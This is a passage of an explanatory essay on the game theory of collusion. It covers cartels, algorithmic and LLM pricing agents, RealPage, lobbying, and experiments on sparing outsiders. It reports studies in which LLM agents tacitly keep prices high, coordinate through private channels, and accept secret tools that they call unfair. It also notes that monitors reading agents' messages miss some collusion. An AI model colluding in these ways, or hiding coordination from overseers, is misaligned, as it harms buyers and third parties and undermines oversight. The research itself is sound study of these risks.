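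Patient sellers can sustain the high price, but they won't necessarily do so, since undercutting every week remains an equilibrium at any discount factor. But two sellers who can talk would both prefer the high price, and the buyers then lose $h$ every week. A price war would benefit the buyers, but under the grim strategy the sellers only threaten one and never have to carry it out.

### Punishments that survive renegotiation

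Once either seller has undercut, the grim strategy leaves both with 2.45 a week, so both would gain by agreeing to drop the punishment and return to 5. A seller who expects this agreement will undercut despite the threat, since 10 now and 5 afterwards is better than 5 throughout. Van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) addresses this problem, which affects the punishments game theorists ordinarily use to prove that patient players can cooperate.

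In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) study how much cooperation remains if a punishment cannot harm both players. An equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if the players never reach a point in their plan where both would prefer to be at another point in it, a definition that Bernheim and Ray also published that year. The grim strategy fails this test because both sellers would rather be at the start of the plan than in the price war.

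A plan with penance passes it. A seller who undercuts must hold the high price for the next two weeks while the other undercuts, so the offender earns 0 and the other earns 10. Then both return to the high price. A seller who skips a week of penance has to start again. The plan has to give each seller a reason to follow it at every stage:

1. Undercutting gains a seller 5 this week and costs 5 in each of the next two. It doesn't pay if $5\delta + 5\delta^2 \ge 5$, which requires $\delta \ge 0.62$. One week of penance would never be enough, because $5\delta$ is always less than 5.
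2. At the start of penance, the offender can expect $V = 5\delta^2/(1-\delta)$. Skipping the first week brings 2.45 and postpones everything else by a week. The offender therefore complies if $V \ge 2.45 + \delta V$, which simplifies to $5\delta^2 \ge 2.45$, or $\delta \ge 0.7$.
3. In the second week, the return to the high price is closer, so complying is easier.
4. The other seller earns 10 in each week of penance, the highest payoff in the table, and has no reason to let the offender off.

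The plan therefore works if the discount factor is at least 0.7, slightly above the minimum of 0.66 for the grim strategy. The sellers together earn 10 in every week of the plan, including the weeks of penance, and no outcome in the table gives them more, so they can never both gain by renegotiating. The pricing game has no strong equilibrium when played once, but it does when repeated if the sellers are patient enough.

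The buyers are worse off under this plan than under the grim strategy. One seller still charges the high price during penance, so the buyers lose $h$ every week, whether or not the sellers keep to their agreement. Under the grim strategy, the buyers would have gained if the cartel broke down.

Such plans exist in many other games. In *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Evans and Maskin (1989) prove that in almost every two-player game with finitely many actions, sufficiently patient players have an equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof and efficient for them. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired the proof under slightly stricter conditions. The check above does not depend on either result.

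### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Human cartels usually communicate, and most are caught because of it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at high prices without communicating. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table as it goes. In each period, two such programs each chose one of 15 prices based on the pair of prices from the previous period. They had no instructions to collude and no prior information about the market.

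Calvano and colleagues measured success by the *profit gain*, which is 0 percent if the sellers earn what they would in the one-off equilibrium and 100 percent if they earn what a monopolist owning both firms would. The profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of settings, and 85 percent in the setting they studied most closely. It fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

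Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut for a single period to find out what kept prices up. The other program cut its own price in response, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and reduced the undercutting program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent. The programs never learned the grim strategy, which punishes a price cut permanently. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the programs' continued experimenting, which would sooner or later have set off a permanent price war by accident. The programs learned temporary punishments instead, which lowered both prices and so gave buyers a few cheaper periods.

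We can work out the buyers' loss from the demand model. *Buyers' surplus* is the most that buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. If both sellers charge $p$ in this market, then the surplus per potential buyer is

$$\tfrac14 \ln\!\big(1 + 2e^{4(2-p)}\big).$$

At the one-off equilibrium price of 1.47, the buyers' surplus is 0.72. A profit gain of 85 percent corresponds to a common price of about 1.77, which reduces the buyers' surplus by about 37 percent, to 0.45. Their loss of 0.26 is larger than the sellers' combined gain of 0.19 because some buyers stop buying.

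Critics doubt how much of this would carry over to real markets. At mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites several papers, including *Artificial Collusion*, for the objections that such programs need long and costly training and that competitors could easily exploit them. Another objection is that the high prices may be a mistake. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes work suggesting that the programs explore too little, discard low prices too early, and fall into a "learning trap". In an older experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, programs without memory, which could not punish anybody, restricted output even more than programs with memory.

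Calvano and colleagues had anticipated the second objection. When they limited their programs' memory or made them discount future profits heavily, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level. At a discount factor of 0.35, below the theoretical threshold of about 0.40 for the grim strategy in their market, the profit gain was 16 percent, and up to 12 points of that could come from the coarse grid of prices. However, only half the sessions in their main setting ended in a Nash equilibrium, though the programs in the other sessions were close to their best replies.

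Buyers pay the same high price whether sellers overlook a profitable chance to undercut it or the threat of punishment makes undercutting unprofitable. In the first case, the price will fall once a better-informed seller notices the chance, so only the second is evidence that stable arrangements harm outsiders.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set prices. In a 2020 version of the study, adoption raised margins by about 9 percent at stations with local competitors and did not change them at stations without any. In markets with only two stations, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted and did not change if only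 one did. The increase took about a year to appear.

If the software had simply predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern suggests that competition softened and drivers paid for it. The researchers could not see inside the software, so they could not tell whether the programs punished undercutting or just stopped trying it.

### Language models as sellers

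The objection about training time does not apply to language models, because they can start setting prices as soon as a company instructs them to. Fish and colleagues ran two copies of GPT-4 as competing sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each model received up to 100 periods of past prices along with its own sales and profits, read its earlier notes, wrote new ones, and chose a price. The models could not communicate, and the researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit without mentioning collusion.

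Fish and colleagues compared two instructions to models that set prices, and prices settled above the one-off equilibrium under both. One instruction repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other noted that undercutting the competitor usually means selling more. The first led to higher prices than the second and to profits close to a monopolist's, even though models given that instruction also answered correctly when asked whether lower prices sell more. A shop owner choosing between the two wordings would have no reason to think that one was worse for customers.

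In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first instruction. The table compares their averages with the two benchmarks. The last column applies the formula for buyers' surplus to the average price, for 100 potential buyers. This somewhat overstates buyers' loss, because actual prices varied around the average and buyers can turn to the cheaper seller.

| | Average price | Profit per seller | Buyers' surplus at that price |
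|---|---|---|---|
| One-off equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.3 | 72 |
| GPT-4, instruction mentioning lower prices | 1.69 | 28.6 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2, instruction stressing profit | 1.79 | 27.2 | 43 |
| One monopolist owning both firms | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33 |

With GPT-5.2, the newer model, buyers still lost up to 40 percent of their surplus, though its profits were only about halfway between the two benchmarks.

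Some of the evidence suggests that the prospect of retaliation helps keep prices high. Fish and colleagues searched the GPT-4 models' notes for mentions of price wars and found 239 in about 88,000 sentences, nearly all about avoiding one. They then restarted the experiment from an earlier point, replacing a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model's next price rose by an average of 0.039, or about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. Such notes therefore do affect prices, but the measured effect is small compared with the gap to be explained. The sellers also tended to follow each other's price changes, more strongly under the instruction that led to higher prices.

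The theory of repeated games implies that less patient sellers should find it harder to collude. Fish and colleagues told the models that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. The average price was 1.685 with this instruction and 1.689 without it. This small difference is weak evidence against the theory, because the instruction is true for any seller with a discount factor below 1, including one at 0.99 who could easily sustain a cartel.

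Other experiments vary the sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two patient agents kept prices up, and that differences between agents weakened this effect. A difference in model size alone did not weaken it and sometimes strengthened it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which studies competition between different language models, also concludes that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents sold several products and chose quantities. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), they divided the market by concentrating on different products, again without communicating.

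If agents can talk, they may form cartels much as people do. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction with an optional chat channel, in which models from every major developer agreed on minimum prices. One agent proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut that price. The agents' instructions gave cumulative profit as the only goal, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do if also told to obey the law. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* surveys similar work from 2025, including auctions in which agents took turns winning and punished members who deviated.

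Telling AI sellers not to collude sometimes works. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a simple request to avoid collusion lowered prices to between 1.03 and 1.05, close to cost and below the one-off equilibrium. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports a study of market governance in which a ban written into the prompt did not reduce collusion, while an enforced ban did. Even if the request always worked, the sellers' owners would gain from leaving it out.

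Buyers may still be left out of the bargain even if they have AI agents. *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. These strategies harmed consumers without any explicit agreement.

### RealPage and American rents

Most of the language-model results come from simulations, but shared software has also allegedly coordinated real prices in the American rental market. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2022 that many large landlords were setting rents with the help of a company called RealPage. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data on their leases and occupancy, and that its software used the pooled data to recommend rents to all of them.

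The complaint put RealPage's share of the market for such software at about 80 percent. It quoted an executive who said "there is greater good in everybody succeeding", where "everybody" meant the landlords. In January 2025 the department added six large landlords to the case. RealPage denied breaking the law and said its customers were free to reject its recommendations.

Economists disagree about how much tenants lost. Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found that buildings using pricing software raised rents faster in good times and cut them faster in bad times, as a landlord with better information would. But they found that the rents fitted a model of coordination among users of the same software better than a model in which each user maximises its own profit. They put the cost of coordination at about 25 dollars a month per flat. In December 2024,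 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated 70 dollars a month, or 3.8 billion dollars in total for 2023. The gap suggests that the estimates depend heavily on assumptions about what rents would otherwise have been.

In October 2025, tenants in a class action announced settlements worth more than 141 million dollars with 26 landlords and managers, including 50 million from Greystar, the largest. The total is less than 4 percent of the White House estimate for a single year, though that estimate also covers landlords who had not settled. A month later, RealPage and the Department of Justice proposed a settlement of the federal case, subject to a judge's approval, in which RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. The company would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old.

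The landlords and RealPage are the players here, and the tenants are outsiders who need housing. The landlords paid RealPage for its service, but none of the money went to tenants until they sued. They could sue because collusion is unlawful in almost all countries and because the data-sharing left evidence. If two landlords' programs had each learned to keep rents high just by observing the market, the case would have been much harder to bring. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements.

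### Lobbying as an auction

Lobbyists can pay the person who makes the decision, whereas a secret cartel often lacks a means of exchange. Bernheim and Whinston analysed such bargains in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986). In a *menu auction*, each bidder offers a decision-maker a list of payments, one for each possible decision. The decision-maker then picks the decision it prefers, taking the payments into account.

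An offer is *truthful* if it reflects how much more the bidder values one decision than another. If one decision is worth 3 more to the bidder than another, the bidder offers 3 more for it, except that no offer can be negative. Bernheim and Whinston show that a bidder always has a truthful offer among its best replies, so it loses nothing by bidding truthfully. If all the bidders make truthful offers in equilibrium, the decision maximises the combined payoff of the bidders and the decision-maker. They also prove that every such equilibrium is coalition-proof, meaning that no group of bidders has a self-enforcing plan to change its offers that would benefit all its members.

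Suppose the companies in the extraction example need an official's permit to extract. With the permit, each company earns 3 instead of 2, and the village loses 100. The official cares a little about the village and would want at least 1.5 in payments to accept its loss.

If neither company offers anything, the official refuses the permit. This is a Nash equilibrium because a company acting alone would have to pay 1.5 for a gain of 1. But if each offers 0.75, the official grants the permit, and each company comes out 0.25 ahead. Neither can offer less without losing the permit, so the agreement is self-enforcing. Splitting the cost is therefore a coalition-proof equilibrium, unlike the one that protected the village.

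The companies pay the official for the damage, at the official's valuation, while the village loses 100 and receives nothing. The payments make the bargain efficient for the three parties to it. They also make extraction possible, since the official would otherwise have refused.

### Tariffs for sale

Grossman and Helpman applied this theory to trade policy in *Protection for Sale* (1994). Each industry's owners want a high price for what they produce and, as consumers, low prices for everything else. Some industries have organised lobbies, which offer the government contributions that depend on the tariffs it sets. The government maximises

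$$\sum_i C_i + aW,$$

where $C_i$ is the contribution from lobby $i$, $W$ is the welfare of the whole population, and $a$ is the weight that the government puts on welfare relative to contributions. With truthful offers, the tariffs maximise the welfare of the organised groups plus $a$ times the welfare of everyone. A gain of one dollar therefore counts as $1+a$ if it goes to a member of an organised group and as $a$ if it goes to anyone else.

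For a small country that cannot influence world prices, the equilibrium tariff $t_i$ on good $i$ satisfies

$$\frac{t_i}{1+t_i} \;=\; \frac{I_i - \alpha_L}{a + \alpha_L}\cdot\frac{z_i}{e_i}.$$

The left-hand side is the tariff as a share of the domestic price. The terms on the right are as follows:

- $I_i$ is 1 if industry $i$ has a lobby and 0 if it does not.
- $\alpha_L$ is the share of the population that belongs to organised groups. It lowers tariffs for organised industries because members of other lobbies also buy the good, and they bid against a higher price.
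- $a$ is the weight on general welfare. As it grows, all tariffs shrink towards zero.
- $z_i$ is domestic output divided by imports. If output is large, a higher price brings the industry's owners a lot, and if imports are small, taxing them distorts the economy less.
- $e_i$ is the elasticity of import demand, roughly the percentage fall in imports when the price rises by 1 percent. The more imports respond, the more damage a tariff does and the lower it is.

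The first fraction comes from the effects of a small rise in the price of good $i$. Per unit of the rise, the industry's owners gain an amount equal to its output, $y_i$. The population as a whole, as buyers and recipients of tariff revenue, loses $y_i$ plus a waste $D_i$ from the imports that the tariff prevents. The organised groups bear a share $\alpha_L$ of this loss. The transfer of $y_i$ from buyers to owners cancels out for the government, so it counts only $aD_i$. The tariff stops rising when $I_i y_i = \alpha_L(y_i + D_i) + aD_i$, which gives $D_i = y_i(I_i-\alpha_L)/(a+\alpha_L)$.

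If a fifth of a country's population belongs to organised groups and $a$ is 9, an organised industry with $z_i/e_i = 2$ gets a tariff of about 21 percent. For an unorganised industry with the same ratio, the government subsidises competing imports by about 4 percent, because the lobbies' members want to buy that good cheaply. People who belong to no lobby pay more for protected goods. If they own part of an unorganised industry, they also earn less from it.

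The contributions go to the government, so they do not compensate these people. When there is only one lobby, its contribution just covers the welfare loss as the government values it, as in the water example. If everybody belonged to some lobby, $\alpha_L$ would be 1 and every tariff would be zero, since the other groups would resist each group's demands with equal force. The groups might still have to pay to keep tariffs at zero. In this model, people are protected by a lobby that bids on their behalf or by a government that values their welfare for its own sake.

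In *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation* (1999), Goldberg and Maggi used American trade barriers in 1983 to estimate the weights the government put on welfare and contributions. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights were about 0.98 and 0.02, which puts $a$ at roughly 50 to 70. The government therefore valued a dollar to an organised citizen only about 2 percent more than a dollar to anyone else. At $a = 50$, the 21 percent tariff in the example above falls to about 3 percent.

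Their result suggests that unorganised citizens lost much less to lobbying over trade than they could under the theory. But the estimate relies on a model that fits the evidence badly in places. The estimate implies that more than four fifths of the population belonged to organised groups, and the model predicts import subsidies for unorganised industries, which governments rarely grant. The estimate is also for an elected government, many of whose voters belonged to no lobby. In the water example, the official puts a weight of only 0.015 on the village's welfare, and the companies can afford the permit at any weight below 0.02.

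## Whether players spare outsiders: experiments with people and AI agents

The official in the water example cares a little about the village, and players can care about outsiders too. If the people who run the two companies would be ashamed to drain a village's wells, they may prefer restraint even though extraction is more profitable. Extraction could then fail the tests of stability when they are applied to what these people actually want. So it matters how much decision-makers care about outsiders, and whether they still act on that concern when they depend on one another's cooperation. Economists have studied this with people and small sums of money. More recently, researchers have given AI agents chances to gain at others' expense, though the victims in the studies below are fellow players, not outsiders.

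### Paying to spare a bystander

Bland and Nikiforakis (2013), in *Tacit Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the extraction example. Two players who cannot talk each choose Low or High. A third participant makes no choice and receives a payoff determined by the other two.

| | Player 2: Low | Player 2: High |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Low** | 5, 5 (outsider 4) | 0, 0 (outsider 0) |
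| **Player 1: High** | 0, 0 (outsider 0) | 7, 7 (outsider z) |

Bland and Nikiforakis varied $z$ from game to game. When $z$ is −8, each player gets 2 more from High/High than from Low/Low, and the outsider gets 12 less. If the players care only about their own money, High/High is the only strong equilibrium whatever $z$ is.

In a separate task, each participant simply picked one of the two matched outcomes, with no partner to second-guess. Only 20 percent picked (5, 5, 4) over (7, 7, −8), according to Bradley (2015), in *Communication and Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities*. To see what this implies, suppose a player values one unit for the outsider as much as $w$ units of their own, and ignore any concern for the other player. Choosing alone, this player prefers the Low outcome if

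$$5 + 4w > 7 - 8w, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > \tfrac16.$$

Under this simple model, four in five participants valued a unit for the outsider at most one-sixth as much as a unit for themselves.

In the game itself, a player also has to guess what the other will do. If the other chooses High, choosing Low leaves everybody with 0, which saves the outsider 8 and costs the player 7, so only someone with $w$ above 7/8 would do it. A player with $w$ between 1/6 and 7/8 prefers the kinder outcome but will choose High, the harmful option, if sure that the other player will too. Consistent with this, Bland and Nikiforakis stress that people who had spared the outsider when choosing alone often behaved as if they were selfish when they had to coordinate.

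The same range of $w$ affects which outcomes are stable. If both players have a $w$ in this range, they would leave High/High together, and Low/Low is the only strong equilibrium. If only one does and the other player is selfish, both outcomes are strong equilibria, because one player would refuse the joint move in each direction. So one caring player is enough to make the kind outcome stable, but the harmful outcome also stays stable unless both players care.

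Bland and Nikiforakis changed their emphasis between versions of the paper. In 2013 they wrote that harm to the outsider had a "limited effect" and that a large majority would take the harmful action for slightly more income. The published version, *Coordination with third-party externalities* (Bland and Nikiforakis, 2015), reports a significant effect. Players were more willing to pay to avoid a large harm than to avoid a small one or to bring about a large benefit. The two accounts are compatible because a statistically significant effect can still leave most behaviour unchanged. The 2015 article also says that many players seemed to ignore even large harms when their own incentives favoured the harmful action.

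Bradley cites several earlier studies in which people cared less about inactive third parties than about others who had a decision to make. In Güth and van Damme (1998), a proposer divided a sum among three people: the proposer, a responder who could reject the division, and a third person who could do nothing. Proposers gave the powerless person very little, and responders rarely rejected a division on that person's behalf. Fear of rejection therefore seems to explain a good part of people's generosity in bargaining games, and it gives them no reason to be generous to outsiders, who cannot reject anything.

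### When the players can talk

Coalitions form by talking, so an experiment without communication leaves out the step that makes the village's safe equilibrium unstable. Bradley added communication in an experiment with ninety students at NYU Abu Dhabi, who played the game in groups of two players and an outsider, with $z$ set to −6. In some sessions, the two players each wrote a short message about what they intended to do, and the experimenter delivered one of the messages at random.

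Fifty percent of players chose Low without messages, and 48 percent did with them. This is weak evidence that talk has no effect, because each condition had only 20 independent observations, so Bradley could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points or more. Receivers did what the message proposed 90 percent of the time, whichever action it was, and this result is more informative. About half the students had preferred the kind outcome when choosing alone, yet those who received a message proposing High usually chose it.

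Without messages, if the two players chose independently, they would have matched on High in a quarter of games and on Low in another quarter, giving each player 3 on average and the outsider −0.5. Half the delivered messages proposed Low. If senders did what they announced and 90 percent of receivers followed, the pairs matched on each action 45 percent of the time, giving each player 5.4 on average and the outsider −0.9. By this estimate, the messages nearly doubled both the players' expected earnings and the outsider's expected loss, because the players matched more often.

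Free conversation among people who care about outsiders can do more to protect them. In *Gender, beliefs, and coordination with externalities*, Cason, Gangadharan and Grossman (2022) put people in groups of three. Members chatted anonymously before each round, then chose separately. If all three picked the selfish option, they earned more and an external party lost a lot. If all three picked the kind option, they earned modestly less. If their choices differed, everyone got nothing, including the external party.

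Cason and colleagues had also given each person an allocation task to do alone. Each additional member who had been kind in that task made the group about 30 percentage points more likely to settle on the kind option. The number of women in the group also mattered, by 5 to 7 points per woman, after controlling for these individual preferences. The theory above implies only that one caring member makes the kind option stable, but the experiment suggests that additional caring members also make the group more likely to choose it.

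How a group makes decisions also affects how it treats outsiders. Ellman and Pezanis-Christou (2010) compared groups that had to reach consensus, groups that averaged their members' proposals, and groups with a boss. The averaging groups treated a passive outsider best. When members could talk, groups with a boss treated the outsider better than consensus groups did. This suggests that coalitions may treat outsiders relatively badly, since a profitable joint deviation also requires every member to want it. A member with scruples can refuse the whole plan but cannot make it a little less harmful, as a member of an averaging group could.

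### When selfishness protects the outsider

Sparing the outsider costs the players money in all these games. In the pricing example, a player would gain money by sparing the outsider, at least in the short run, because undercutting is both the selfish choice and the one that can bring prices down. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, tested a game like the pricing example, a prisoner's dilemma in which the players' cooperation harms an outsider. They give cartels as the standard illustration.

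Many people cooperate in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma if they expect the other player to do the same. Engel and Zhurakhovska found that people were significantly less willing to do so when cooperation hurt an outsider. They ruled out a dislike of unequal payoffs, a wish to return favours and a wish to maximise the total as explanations. The only explanation that fitted was *guilt aversion*, which is roughly a reluctance to let people down relative to what they expect. The guilt was strongest when players made themselves richer at the outsider's expense.

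*Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022) further supports this with a similar experiment in which mutual cooperation could harm a passive third party. Women prone to guilt cooperated less when the third party could be harmed, whether or not they knew anything about the other player. Without the harm, men and women cooperated equally often.

Even if sellers in real markets feel the same guilt, it gives buyers limited protection. A seller who feels guilty about a cartel can undercut the others and profit from it. But once sellers meet every week and can punish each other, undercutting becomes expensive, and sellers have to weigh guilt against profit, as players do in Bland and Nikiforakis's game.

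### Small stakes and single meetings

The sums in these experiments are small. In Bradley's, one unit was worth 10 dirhams, so choosing High together brought each player an extra 20 dirhams (about 5 US dollars) and cost the outsider 100 (about 27 dollars). Every participant received 60 dirhams at the start to cover losses. This was the most an outsider could lose, so nobody could leave with less money than they came with.

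It is hard to know how behaviour would change at higher stakes, because a larger gain is more tempting but a larger harm is more of a deterrent. People who take 5 dollars at a stranger's expense might refuse to ruin the stranger for 5,000 dollars, or they might take the money and convince themselves that they were not to blame. Researchers cannot test this in a laboratory because they may not ruin a participant. The evidence supports only a narrower claim, that some people will give up a little money to spare an outsider a moderate loss, and that fewer do so when they have to coordinate with someone who might not do the same.

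Even that share varies widely between groups of people. In Bradley's allocation task, 48 percent chose to spare the outsider, compared with 20 percent in Bland and Nikiforakis's, although the harm was slightly smaller. Bradley points out that NYU Abu Dhabi is a very small institution, where many participants would have known each other. The outsider may have been a friend of a friend. Two companies would probably be less inclined to spare a village they have never visited.

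Bland and Nikiforakis used one-shot games, which remove some of the pressures that protect outsiders in ordinary life. An anonymous player who never meets the outsider cannot get a bad reputation, and the outsider cannot complain. But one-shot games also remove things that help players collude, such as experience of what a partner will do and the chance to punish a partner who stops cooperating. In the last section, repetition made the sellers' high price self-enforcing. One-shot games are therefore better evidence of people's willingness to cause harm than of whether a harmful arrangement would last.

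### A definition of collusion that counts losers

Research on AI agents needs a criterion for when coordination counts as collusion. A widely used one comes from Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their setting is the *partially observable stochastic game*, which unfolds over many steps, involves chance, and shows each player only part of the situation. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, give the definition in terms of payoffs. Let $\pi$ describe how everyone would otherwise play and $\pi'$ how they play once a group $C$ coordinates. The group colludes if

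$$U_j(\pi') > U_j(\pi) \ \text{ for } j \in C \quad\text{and}\quad U_i(\pi') < U_i(\pi) \ \text{ for } i \notin C,$$

where $U$ is a player's expected payoff. The first condition is the one that a coalition's deviation has to meet in the test for strong equilibrium. The second adds that the players outside the group lose. In the coin game, players 1 and 2 collude against player 3 when they switch to tails together.

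The second condition covers only players. In the extraction example both players belong to the group, so the condition applies to nobody and the village's loss of 100 isn't counted. If we list the village as a third player with no choices to make, the move from restraint to extraction changes the three payoffs by +1, +1 and −100, which is a clear case of collusion under the definition. Listing the village did not change which outcomes were stable under the strict tests, and it doesn't change the agents' incentives. But an auditor who lists everyone affected can use the definition to recognise harm to outsiders.

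As Zeng and Rudzicz write it, the definition also seems to require that everyone outside the group loses. If the auditor had also listed a bottled-water company that profits from the village's dry wells, the deal would no longer count as collusion. Requiring that at least one outside party lose would fix this, but the definition would then cover a great deal of ordinary competition.

### Offering agents a secret advantage

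Zeng and Rudzicz used two four-player games to test whether AI agents would choose to collude if given the means. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down, claim that they match a target card, and risk elimination if they lose a challenge. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans a polluted river, and can briefly freeze each other.

The researchers offered an agent a tool, which was either a private channel to one other player or a private hint on how to play as a pair. The hint for Liar's Bar was that partners should never challenge each other and should challenge everyone else. The researchers stated in the offer that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted named a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also accepted. Refusing carried no explicit penalty.

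Ten of the twelve language models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time, often while writing in their explanations that the tool was unfair. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. Zeng and Rudzicz then offered these two models the same secret tools in neutral words, without mentioning unfairness or opponents. They also offered fair tools that every player could have. The table gives the acceptance rates.

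| | Secret channel, called unfair | Secret channel, neutral wording | Secret hint, called unfair | Secret hint, neutral wording | Fair tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-72B distinguished fair tools from unfair ones when the offer labelled them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused even tools open to all, yet always accepted the secret channel when the wording was neutral, so its refusals are hard to read as concern for the other players. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the labelled offer and accepted the neutral one.

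Accepting a private channel is arguably not the same as agreeing to hurt anybody. People accept private channels all the time, and the neutral offer gave the models less reason to think about the other players. I would not call it a betrayal if a person accepted such an offer, and I would be just as cautious in describing a model's choice.

 

In practice, though, whoever makes an offer chooses its wording, and a company that wants its agents to coordinate will not describe the arrangement as unfair. An agent that refuses only offers labelled as harmful will protect outsiders only when someone has already noticed the harm and chosen to mention it.

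The agents' instructions also explain some of the collusion. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the line telling the models to maximise survival and points, the eight open-weight models behaved as before, but acceptance of the secret hint fell from 100 to 14 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 100 to 24 percent for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 still accepted the secret channel every time.

Requiring both partners to consent prevented most of GPT-4.1's alliances. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97 percent of the hint offers it accepted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always declined, so only 3 percent of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active alliance. One unwilling member can block a coalition that depends on it, but only until the others learn to ask someone else.

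When alliances did form, their members coordinated against the other players and pulled ahead in score. Zeng and Rudzicz tested this part with four small open-weight models and three random seeds. The partners learned from the hint whom to spare, so the result partly shows that the models follow advice. The victims were the other two players in each game, who could challenge, freeze or outplay the alliance. The models' willingness to gain an edge over rivals in a bluffing game may be weak evidence of how they would treat a bystander.

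### Measuring harm to a shared task

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, studied agents that are supposed to be working together, for example on assigning software tasks or transferring hospital patients. The designer writes down a joint objective $F$, which scores every combination of the agents' actions. Nakamura and colleagues compare the score under normal operation, $F(x^*)$, with the score when a group of at least two agents coordinates on something else, $F(\tilde x)$. The group is *Δ-collusive* if the loss, or *regret*, is at least some positive amount:

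$$F(x^*) - F(\tilde x) \ge \Delta.$$

They then gave two agents a secret channel without telling them to misuse it. Across nineteen models, they found signs of collusion both in the agents' actions and in their messages, as rated by another language model. Some of these signs are mild. In one sample message, an agent claims a poster-copying job that suits its skills and suggests that its partner take another so they don't both do the same one, which most managers would welcome. In a sample from agents that were told to collude, one agent proposes to prank the teacher while the rest of the class does the heavy work.

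The agents' messages often did not match their actions. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for cases where agents plan to collude but then mostly choose actions that serve the joint task. In slides on the study, they name Kimi-K2-Instruct and Kimi-K2-Thinking as models whose messages suggested collusion but whose actions did not. With Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, the model that rated the messages did not predict collusion accurately. So an overseer who reads only the agents' messages will raise some false alarms and miss some real cases.

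The party that loses here is the team as a whole, or the designer whose objective it serves. An outsider's welfare counts only if the designer includes it in the objective $F$. Suppose the two water agents' joint objective is to maximise their combined payoff. Extraction then scores 6 and has no regret. Restraint scores 4, so two agents that privately agreed to spare the village would have a regret of 2, and the audit would wrongly flag them as colluders.

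### Cooperation as the measure of safety

The same issue affects *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test. The researchers took a catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks and had GPT-5.1 turn those involving several decision-makers into short scenarios. Each scenario follows one of six standard two-player games. In one prisoner's dilemma, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. After filtering, 1,535 scenarios remained.

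Cobben and colleagues gave these games to 15 models, which on average chose the action that maximises the two players' combined payoff 61 percent of the time. The rate was lowest, at 47 percent, in both the prisoner's dilemma and a game where the players want to match but disagree on how. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. Changes to the games, such as adding a mediator, improved results by up to 31 percent.

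In the Stag Hunt, the outcome that is best for both players is also the only strong equilibrium, but a player who aims for it does badly if the other does not. The AI models chose the action leading to it only 57 percent of the time, so the stability tests are an imperfect guide to what AI agents do. Agents that cannot talk will often miss the coalition-stable outcome. Missing it protects outsiders if that outcome is harmful and hurts them if it is benign.

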